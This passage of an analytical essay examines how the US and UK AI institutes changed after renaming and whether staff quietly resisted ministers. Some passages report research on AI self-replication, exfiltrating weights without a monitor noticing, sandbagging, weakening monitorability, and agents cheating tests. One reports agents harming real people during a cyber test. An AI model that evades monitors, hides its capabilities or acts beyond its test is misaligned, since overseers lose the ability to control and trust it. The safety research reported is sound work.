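A more important change was in who directed the institute. In October Reuters reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had apparently invited the two men to help manage the institute six months earlier, around April, the month Burns lost his post. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the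 institute's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made.

The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Its two anonymous sources said the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story did not name. This may be a later stage of the same plan or a substitute for it. According to the headline, however, staff were already reporting there. The sources knew about continuing discussions but had left the government, so they may not have known exactly what had been settled.

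Critics feared that the White House would alter or bury findings that technology companies disliked. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Both views have some merit. Transformer's main complaint in July was that nobody with power had to listen to the institute's experts, and working closer to the president might help with that. But the president's advisers can easily ignore a finding that only they see.

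An informal arrangement can leave career experts unsure who is responsible for a decision. If Lutnick orders an evaluator to drop a test, she knows the order is his and can object to him, and Congress can ask him about it. If a White House aide suggests dropping it in a meeting, she may not know whether that is an order. She could comply with something her own department never wanted, or carry on and offend someone more powerful.

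It was also unclear who her superiors were. The Commerce Department said in July that it expected to name a new director within weeks. On 8 November Raman was still the institute's acting director while also running NIST, and there is no sign of a permanent appointment since. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating the government's AI policy. In late November DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would also run the national cyber director's office until the Senate confirmed a new head. If the institute's officials still reported to that office, they would now be answering informally to Clayton.

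## What did staff at the UK AI institute do after it was renamed?

Staff at the UK institute have had a clearer idea than their American counterparts of whom they answer to. They work for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Peter Kyle, who ran the department in February 2025, announced the new name and explained it to Parliament. He also said that their work would stay the same, and it changed very little.

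### What ministers said would change

Kyle made the announcement at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris. Fortune (2025) compared his remarks with the Trump administration's calls to be less risk-averse about AI. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that the institute's work "won't change". The release also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

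Both statements could be true only if the institute had never focused on those subjects. Kyle told Parliament more or less that on 24 February, when he said in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

The government had described the institute differently in November 2023, when the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak launched it. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, staff would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the likely subjects of early tests.

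Kyle's account fits the institute's published research better than it fits the founding plans. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 25 posts between February 2024 and the renaming, and none of their titles mentions bias. Most concern dangerous capabilities, safeguards or methods of testing. Some posts may have covered bias without naming it in the title, and staff don't publish all their tests. But Kyle seems to have removed a subject that was more prominent in the plans than in the work, which means few specialists can have lost the research they joined to do.

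Kyle also gave staff new tasks. A criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, starting with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Staff would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and build on the expertise of the government's cybersecurity centre. In his letter to a committee chair, Kyle said he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including "open" models that anyone can download. His department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as a competition to find ways to reduce discrimination by AI.

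Kyle also kept on the institute's agenda the risk that AI models might themselves become dangerous. A minister interested only in crime and defence might have dropped it. He told Parliament that the institute would be "critical" to dealing with that risk.

### Which research grew and which disappeared

The AI Security Institute set out its new programme in *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025, less than three months after the renaming. The table compares the programme with the 2023 plan.

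| Subject | Plan of November 2023 | Agenda of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | A likely subject of early tests, with possible tools for finding bias in training data | Not among the research areas |
| Wider social effects | Privacy, democracy and trust in institutions | "Societal resilience", a new activity covering job losses, unstable markets and overreliance on AI |
| Manipulation and persuasion | One of several social effects | A research area of its own, called "human influence" |
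| Crime | Mainly cybercrime | A research area of its own |
| Cyber-attacks, and chemical and biological weapons | A priority | Still a priority |
| Loss of control | A priority for testing | Research on autonomous systems, and separate research on ways to control them |
| Alignment | No separate programme, though the plan included basic safety research | A research area of its own |

Staff acknowledged that politics had influenced the agenda, writing that they had changed their programme in response to "government and international priorities" as well as new AI capabilities and risks.

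The research on loss of control became more ambitious. Staff built 50 tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet without human help. In one, a model has to complete an ordinary task while copying out a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, without another AI system noticing. Staff also planned to study sandbagging, in which a model does badly on a test to hide what it can do. A model might do this only when it detects a test, or only after a certain date.

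The alignment research dealt with longer-term problems. Its first aim was to find ways to keep AI systems honest even when they become far more capable than people. Staff wanted to prove mathematically that a system would be honest if its training ran to completion, and to test by experiment whether real training gets that far. A minister who thought the institute too speculative could easily have cut this work.

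Staff also continued to research AI's social effects. They published studies of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters (September 2025), how AI models persuade people (December 2025) and why they flatter users (April 2026). With the government's new Future of Work Unit, they tested how much AI helps people with common office tasks. Kyle had excluded bias and freedom of speech, but not every question about AI and society. The study of voters came closest to the excluded subjects, because arguments about misinformation are often about free speech, and staff published it openly.

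The institute split its Safety Cases team into several because different risks need different research, according to *Reflections on AISI*, a May 2026 essay by its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Companies already had safeguards against biological misuse, for example, so staff could try to break them. But no company had defences in place against a disobedient AI system when staff began studying how to control one, so they had to simulate some before they could attack them. An observer might still suspect that Kyle's department had objected to the word "safety", because the institute's blog last used the label "Safety Cases" on 10 February 2025, four days before the renaming. However, the institute has continued to publish safety cases under other teams' names.

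In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was advertising jobs in alignment, human influence, chemical and biological risks, and cyber and autonomous systems. It was evidently still recruiting for much of the research it had planned under its old name, though a handful of adverts can't show whether a team has grown.

### The Alignment Project

The institute made its largest public commitment to alignment after it was renamed. On 30 July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside researchers. The fund offered grants of up to £1 million, computing power from Amazon's cloud business and possible investment from private funders, according to the UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

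Kyle announced the fund himself, five months after he dropped "safety" from the institute's name. The minister said that alignment was "at the heart of the work the Institute has been leading since day one". In the same press release, Irving warned that highly capable AI systems could act "beyond our ability to control". The fund supports research into this danger, which is one of the most speculative that safety researchers worry about.

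The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for alignment research grants, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. In February 2026 the institute announced grants for 60 projects, about 7% of the applications.

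The projects vary widely. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying what rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control, including whether making the systems forget things would help. Two Stanford researchers are working on the algorithms that adjust a model during training. They hope to make it easier to predict which of many possible solutions an algorithm will settle on, so that developers can steer training towards safer results.

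By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced the increase and the first grants at a summit in India, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The backers also include two public research funders, several charities, Anthropic and Microsoft. It isn't clear how much of the £27 million came from taxpayers.

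The Alignment Project was therefore government policy, and the institute's staff carried it out. But ministers often announce ideas that their officials suggested, and the public record doesn't show whose idea the fund was. If the institute's scientists persuaded Kyle to support it, they used voice successfully and in private.

Ministers also promised a second round of grants for the summer of 2026. By August, however, the AI Security Institute said on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, but the first round had awarded over £27 million, according to the same page, so the money may have run out. Irving had announced his departure that spring, and the prime minister had changed too. Either could have contributed, but no public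 evidence connects them to the decision.

### Monitoring AI agents

The institute's most recent work on loss of control concerns AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers often use a second AI model to monitor an agent by reading a record of its actions, the reasoning it writes down as it works, or both. The monitor can block a harmful step before the agent takes it, but only if what it reads reveals the harm.

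In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) warned that such oversight would probably get harder unless somebody acted. Staff then tracked the problem while testing new models before release. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

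The Alignment Project came from a minister, while the December report came from the institute itself, but the report was hardly unauthorised. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls the subject a priority, and Kyle had told Parliament that the institute would work on the danger of AI systems escaping human oversight.

Staff had also seen the danger first-hand. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during one of its own cyber tests. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet controls and introduced live monitoring. By 1 October it was ready to resume most testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment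 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was a response to the incident, though someone who saw only the gap in testing could easily have blamed politicians.

### Geoffrey Irving's reasons for leaving

Irving's departure is the best documented. He left Google DeepMind to join the institute as a research director in December 2023, started work the following April, and later became chief scientist. He stayed for more than a year after the renaming. In his May 2026 essay, he announced that he would soon return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, start a nonprofit for alignment research, and continue to advise the institute.

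He had mixed feelings about leaving and called the institute his favourite job to date. He wrote that his reasons for joining still applied, because technical safety research was too slow and governments had a large part to play in coordinating AI developers. He didn't mention the change of name.

Irving thought that friction with the rest of government had "in many ways reduced over time". In his view, when staff used their freedom to produce results, officials tended to give them more freedom. He had seen technical research influence important policy decisions, mostly out of public view. In his first few days, for instance, colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the safety commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul.

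When Irving joined the institute, he wrote that governments could make AI safer by increasing the number of safe and beneficial actions open to people. In 2026 he wrote that this range of actions had seemed to shrink in the years since, though it had recently "expanded enormously". He didn't say why it had shrunk. The institute was renamed during those years, but the US administration also changed and AI companies competed heavily with each other.

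His essay also suggests a professional reason for leaving. At first he spent about 80% of his technical advising on safety cases, but by the end he spent only 20% on alignment and the rest on advising most of the institute's research teams. When he left DeepMind, he assumed that most good safety research belonged inside AI companies, which have the best access to advanced models. He had since come to think that companies' safety teams explored too few strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent organisations could try others. A nonprofit would let him concentrate on alignment, the research he cared about most.

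Irving's account is good evidence that he didn't leave in protest. He had reason to be polite, because he would continue as an adviser and was helping his colleagues to recruit. But he went well beyond politeness by urging other senior researchers to "come and do my job", which he would be unlikely to do if he thought politicians had spoiled it. His account is weaker evidence about junior staff, who had less influence and probably less freedom.

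### Other departures and arrivals

Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up her full-time work at the end of September 2026. She had previously led OpenAI's governance team. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes her decision to "personal circumstances". She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford.

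Andy Burnham had recently replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and prime ministers often choose new advisers. But Burnham publicly thanked Leung and kept her in government, so there is no sign that either of them wanted to stop working together.

The directors changed as well. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director from at least December 2025 until at least May 2026. By late November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the institute's directors and signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnikell had already contributed to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). There is no public explanation of why Beaumont left the post, but interim directors normally expect to be replaced.

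There are no official turnover figures for the institute. In May 2024 it had just over 30 researchers, and by mid-2026, as the AI Security Institute, it had more than 100 technical staff. That growth could mean that 70 people joined and nobody left, or that 95 joined and 25 left. Either way, the institute had no great difficulty attracting people after the renaming. It also had £66 million a year to spend and priority access to some of the government's most powerful computers.

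### Pay, publication and access to ministers

Technical staff took these jobs despite the pay. Those below senior leadership could earn at most £145,000 a year in 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Many had turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026.

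People who accept so large a pay cut presumably value the work itself. If a minister cancelled that work, they would have little reason to stay and could quickly find other jobs. Kyle may have left the safety research alone partly because he feared losing such people, as in the model by Clark, Golder and Golder. But he may simply have thought the research useful, and he never publicly said he worried about losing scientists.

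Some staff described their time at the institute as a "tour of duty". People who think of a government job this way plan to leave after a few years, so their departures are weak evidence that they objected to the minister.

Staff also kept a good deal of freedom to publish. The institute's blog lists 23 posts from the 12 months before the renaming, 33 from the 12 months after it, and another 39 from then until late October 2026. Some of this increase must be due to staff growth. The monitoring reports name their authors, and one researcher wrote an informal version of *Loss of Oversight* for LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Such publications build a scientist's reputation outside government and so improve her job prospects there. British staff published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 even during the reported pause in the US institute's publications.

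The institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Its 2025 agenda gives no details of its work on dangerous science and says the work is too sensitive for staff to publish all their methods and aims. A chemist at the institute may therefore have much less to show a future employer than a colleague who studies persuasion.

Access to politicians gave senior staff another reason to stay. Until September 2026 Leung advised the prime minister while helping to run the institute, so its scientists had a colleague who could take their findings straight to Downing Street. Irving advertised access to very senior decision-makers as one of the job's attractions. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and Downing Street published the letter from the AI Security Institute the next day. People who can raise a concern with the prime minister have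 less need to write an open letter, but they risk falling into Thomson's effectiveness trap, in which officials keep quiet to preserve their influence.

The leaders' backgrounds probably made the turn towards security easier to accept. Some of them had trained at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and Beaumont came from GCHQ, an intelligence agency. Other staff had worked in Downing Street or national security. Working more closely with the defence laboratory would have seemed normal to a former GCHQ official. A machine-learning researcher could keep studying deceptive models, because a model that deceives its operators is also a security problem.

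In some respects, AI companies limit the institute's staff more than ministers do, because the institute can't force a company to hand over a model. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) praise the institute for bringing skilled people into government on lower salaries, but warn that its access to unreleased models is under threat because it depends on companies' goodwill. Researchers could lose the chance to test the newest models even if ministers didn't change the institute's instructions.

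### Who objected

No employee of the UK institute is publicly known to have protested or resigned over the renaming. The objections came from outside. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the partnership with the defence laboratory on the grounds that advanced AI models have security weaknesses that could themselves endanger the country.

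Staff may have shared these worries. Anyone who had hoped to study discrimination had a reason to object, but there were probably few of them, and they could have left unnoticed. Staff who were uneasy about defence work would have needed permission to say so in public. Staff at the Alan Turing Institute complained to a charity regulator that summer, but the UK AI institute is part of a government department and has no equivalent regulator.

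Most of the institute's researchers also had little to protest. The minister had kept their research on dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and within six months he announced millions of pounds for alignment research.

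## How can resistance be told apart from obedience, habit and ordinary turnover?

Peter Kyle told Parliament that the UK institute would keep studying the danger of losing control of AI. If he had said nothing, some outsiders might have called it defiance when the renamed safety institute continued much of its old research. When politicians say less than Kyle did, as they often do, observers need other evidence to judge whether staff are resisting.

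### Five reasons why old work continues

Take the pesticide laboratory again. A year after its minister told it to drop long-term health studies and help manufacturers instead, its toxicologists are still running the studies. There are at least five possible explanations:

- The toxicologists are covertly resisting. They know the minister wants the studies to end, and they are hiding them from him.
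- The minister has given them permission, perhaps in a letter that lets them finish any study they had already begun.
- The minister is indifferent. He announced the change in a speech and never asked about it again, so staff carry on from habit.
- Staff have relabelled the studies as "product assurance", which fits his new priorities.
- The new mission needs the old methods. Foreign regulators won't approve a pesticide without long-term data, so the laboratory can't help manufacturers without running much the same studies.

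The old studies continue in all five cases, so other evidence has to distinguish them.

| Explanation | Funding | Publication | Secrecy | Response to a direct order to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert resistance | Comes out of money meant for other work | Rare, or through outsiders without approval | Staff hide the work from the minister | Staff say they have stopped, but continue |
| Permission | Part of the approved budget | Open, sometimes with the minister's endorsement | None towards the minister | Staff stop, perhaps after arguing |
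| Indifference above | Last year's budget, renewed without much thought | Routine and little noticed | None, but nobody asks | Staff stop, perhaps after arguing |
| Relabelled work | Awarded under the new priority | Familiar findings in new vocabulary | The work is visible, but staff don't mention its history | Staff stop, or find another name for it |
| New mission, old methods | Rises and falls with the new mission | Mostly results that serve the new mission | Whatever the new mission requires | Staff stop, and the new mission suffers |

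Secrecy is evidence of resistance only if staff are hiding the work from the people they answer to, because a security institute keeps much from the public with its minister's approval.

A direct order is the best test of whether staff are resisting, but politicians often give vague ones. An instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" is so open to interpretation that it is hard to disobey. A minister can learn almost as much as from a direct order by asking the toxicologists what they are working on. If they carried on from habit, they have no reason to lie, whereas resisters must either lie or admit what they are doing.

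Relabelling studies is the hardest case to classify. Some of the officials Kucinskas interviewed changed their vocabulary for every new administration and considered this routine. Staff are quietly resisting if they chose the new name because the minister would not approve the studies if he knew exactly what they were. If he would still approve, the new name is only a change in presentation.

The explanations can also be true together. A laboratory might have permission for two studies, continue three from habit, and hide one.

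### How much continued work should change our minds

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 redirected teams, or 20%, are secretly resisting. If 90% of the resisting teams continue their old work, that is 180 teams. If 80% of the other 800 also continue, for one of the innocent reasons, that is another 640. Of the 820 teams that continue, 180 are resisting, or about 22%. Learning that a team has continued its old work therefore raises the chance that it is resisting by only about two percentage points.

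Now suppose the minister bans publication and a team's results appear anyway. If 30% of the 200 resisting teams would publish despite a ban, that makes 60. If 2% of the other 800 would publish by mistake or through a misunderstanding, that makes 16. Of the 76 teams that publish, 60 are resisting, so the chance that this team is resisting rises from 20% to about 79%.

The difference arises because continued work is only 1.125 times as likely if the team is resisting as if it is not, whereas forbidden publication is 15 times as likely.

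This method is easy to misuse by counting the same evidence more than once. Someone who saw ten old projects continue and treated each as a separate clue would raise their estimate of the chance of resistance from 20% to 45%. But one decision by the minister could explain all ten, in which case they would be only slightly stronger evidence than a single project.

The result for forbidden publication also depends heavily on the invented figures. If the chance of resistance starts at 5%, it rises to only 44%. The 2% figure assumes that the ban clearly covered the report. If the ban had exceptions that outsiders didn't know about, and an innocent team therefore had a 20% chance of publishing, the chance of resistance would rise only from 20% to 27%.

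### How many departures are unusual

Departures need a similar calculation. Suppose an institute has 40 staff and an average of 15%, or six people, leave in an ordinary year. If each person decides independently, eight or more will leave by chance in about 24% of years, even if nothing has upset anyone. Eleven or more would leave by chance in less than 5% of years, and 11 is the lowest number for which this is true.

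The 15% is an assumption, and real rates vary widely. In Britain, 6.9% of civil servants left the service in 2025–26 and 3.1% resigned, according to Markson (2026) in *Civil Service Statistics*. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) also counts moves between departments, giving rates of 12.7% for 2023–24 and 8.9% for 2024–25. The Institute for Government puts the median for private-sector service organisations at 15% in 2021.

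Congress's auditors found that about 15% of all staff at 11 US agencies left in 2025, as did 19% of those on probation, according to E&E News' *Under Trump 2.0, new feds make a quick exit*. That year the government also lost more than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health, which The Daily Beast puts at 14% of all those it employed. A report by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, found especially heavy losses among technology professionals, according to MeriTalk.

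Here is how surprising eight departures from a staff of 40 would be at each of these rates.

| Group whose rate is used | Yearly rate | Expected departures | Chance of eight or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK civil service, leaving altogether, 2025–26 | 6.9% | 2.8 | 0.5% |
| UK civil service, including moves between departments, 2024–25 | 8.9% | 3.6 | 2% |
| The same, 2023–24 | 12.7% | 5.1 | 13% |
| US federal scientists and other specialists with doctorates, 2025 | 14% | 5.6 | 19% |
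| UK private-sector services, 2021; all staff at 11 US agencies, 2025 | 15% | 6 | 24% |
| Probationary staff at the 11 US agencies, 2025 | 19% | 7.6 | 50% |

None of these rates is specific to AI researchers, and neither institute publishes its own. The British rates are probably lower than normal turnover at a technical institute, since more than half of civil servants work in operational jobs such as running prisons or paying benefits, and few of them have offers from AI companies.

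The American rates have the opposite problem, because 2025 was an unusual year. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce's Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025) reports that the government's personnel office classed 129,000 of about 317,000 federal departures, or 41%, as routine. If the same share applied at the 11 agencies, routine turnover there would have been about 6%, close to the long-run average that Bolton and colleagues found. But the 129,000 could easily include people who quit in disgust.

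Ordinary turnover is much higher still when staff see a government job as a tour of duty. If they typically stay for three years, about a third leave each year once the institute has stopped growing, or about 13 out of 40. Eight departures would then be fewer than usual, so we can't say whether eight is a lot without knowing how long people normally stay.

Even with a good estimate of ordinary turnover, a count of departures can be weak evidence that redirection has made more people leave. Suppose an institute has 40 staff, and there is a 20% chance that redirection has raised its yearly turnover from 15% to 25%. Eight departures in a year would raise that chance only to 21%, because that number is almost equally likely at either rate. Twelve would raise it to about 78%. But even a real increase in turnover could come from better job offers or fear of dismissal rather than resistance.

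Looking at who left is more informative. Suppose that five of the eight came from a team of ten whose research the minister had cut. If departures were unrelated to the cut, two from that team would be typical, and five or more would happen only about 1.5% of the time. Five departures would therefore be good evidence that the cut had driven people out, though some may have gone because they had nothing left to do.

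### What the tests show about the two institutes

There is unusually direct evidence that staff at the UK institute had ministers' permission for their work. Kyle set out what he wanted in a letter to a committee chair, and later ministers kept to it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question about loss of control, Narayan (2026) confirmed that the institute was researching the subject. Staff were also open about how they paid for alignment research. Irving appealed on social media for donors to fill a gap of £13–17 million in the Alignment Project's funding, which would be unusual if staff were hiding the programme from their minister.

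The US institute offers a better test because officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to pause its public reports on AI models. Six weeks later, on 23 July, it and its British counterpart published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Someone who knew only these two facts and applied the invented figures for forbidden publication might conclude that staff were probably resisting.

The details suggest that publishing the Kimi K3 assessment was routine work rather than resistance. CAISI (2026) appeared on the official website of the institute's parent agency and was updated on 12 August. The Commerce Department had removed a page about testing agreements within a week in May, so it could have removed this one. The findings were also favourable to American companies. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, whereas the most capable American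 models reached step 28.5. CAISI had published a similar result for an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which it found to be the most capable Chinese model at its release but less capable than the leading American models.

Covert resisters would be unlikely to publish so visibly. Suppose there was a 5% chance that they would, and a 25% chance that officials had made an exception for a report like this. Seeing the report would then reduce the chance of resistance from 20% to about 5%. These figures are also invented, but they show that publication during a ban can be evidence against quiet resistance.

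In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale developed the questions with the US institute under an agreement announced in February 2025, before the institute was renamed. When Scale tested about 30 models, they usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous.

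The administration may well have wanted this research, although an outside partner publishing work that had begun under the safety institute could look like a way round the pause. The government had chosen chemistry as the subject, according to the company's head of policy, who discussed the project openly with FedScoop and hoped for more similar work. An administration worried about chemical weapons had good reason to want such a test.

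The departure test can't be applied to either institute because the number of ordinary staff who left is not public. A few prominent departures are weak evidence of discontent, since an institute with 100 technical staff and 15% annual turnover would lose 15 people in a normal year.

Here are the most likely explanations for what staff did.

| Conduct | Most likely explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
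| UK research on loss of control and alignment | Permission | High |
| UK studies of persuasion and political misinformation | Permission or indifference | Moderate |
| US tests of American models | Permission | High |
| US evaluations of Chinese models | A new mission that needs old methods | High |
| US work on the DualChem benchmark | Permission | High |
| US research on AI agents that cheat in tests | A new mission, relabelling or habit | Low |
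| Halt to US reports on American models | Obedience | Moderate |
| US report on Kimi K3 during the pause | Permission for an exception | Moderate |
| Departures of ordinary staff from either institute | Unknown | None |

### The best cases for and against quiet resistance

Staff at both institutes had a motive to resist. Many had joined to make AI safer, and some held strong views about policy. In August 2026, Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow AI development was "now". Staff also had some opportunity to resist, because politicians depend on technical staff to tell them what a project is for. A researcher could describe a study of deceptive models as protection against sabotage, and few ministers could judge whether that was her real reason.

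Much of what the institutes do is also secret, so a good deal of resistance would not appear in the public record. A staff member may have told the *Wall Street Journal* about the order to stop publishing. Staff may also have influenced the instructions themselves, for example by drafting Kyle's statement that security had always been the institute's focus. That would be voice rather than quiet resistance.

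One reason to doubt that staff quietly resisted is that nobody has identified a clear order they disobeyed at either institute. The UK institute left bias out of its research programme after Kyle excluded it, and the US institute largely stopped publishing when officials told it to. People who disliked their new instructions could also leave for jobs that paid far more, so they had less reason than most civil servants to stay and risk deceiving a minister.

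The Trump administration has also been quick to accuse career staff of sabotage, as Zeldin did at the EPA, but no official is publicly known to have accused the US institute's staff of it. In October the administration was reportedly planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. Politicians don't usually bring suspected saboteurs closer to their most important decisions, though the administration might have wanted to watch these officials more closely.

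The case against quiet resistance is considerably stronger than the case for it. The case against is based on what staff and ministers did, while the case for relies mostly on motive and on how much outsiders can't see. Successful resistance would leave little trace, but so would no resistance, so the lack of a trace is weak evidence for either. Quiet resistance is very unlikely to explain the UK institute's main safety research, because ministers publicly took credit for that research. At the US institute, some staff may well have described old projects in ways that would please their new superiors. Deliberate disobedience is less likely, though outsiders can't rule it out.

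### Records that would decide the matter

The most useful records are the written instructions, with their dates and exact wording, because nobody can show that staff disobeyed an order without knowing what it was. The June order to the US institute is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it covered Chinese models. Such documents are hard to get. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House cyber office declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing scheme. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September.

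The approval file for the Kimi K3 report would also help. If an official with the authority to make exceptions had signed off on the report, the obvious explanation would be that staff had permission to publish it. If staff had posted it without the usual approval, the case for resistance would be much stronger.

Researchers could compare rejected project proposals with the institutes' computing logs to see whether staff ran work that the new leaders had refused. AI experiments need a lot of computing power, and the logs usually show who ran what and when. If a director turned down a study in March and the logs showed the same team running it in May under another project's name, that would be close to proof of resistance. If staff had never proposed anything outside the new priorities, they might have agreed with those priorities or been censoring themselves. Drafts and emails might show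 which.

Researchers studying departures would need to know each person's team, contract length, reason for leaving and next job. Official US statistics are far too coarse for this. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, points out that one category in those statistics now combines deaths with disciplinary dismissals. Exit interviews are useful but probably understate protest, because people who are leaving may need a reference from the employer interviewing them. An outside researcher who spoke to the same people two years later might get franker answers, though some would remember their motives as better than they were.

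Legislators are better placed than researchers to demand these records, but they also have trouble getting access. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that the UK institute took almost two months to answer a meeting request, and then offered a date when members would be away.
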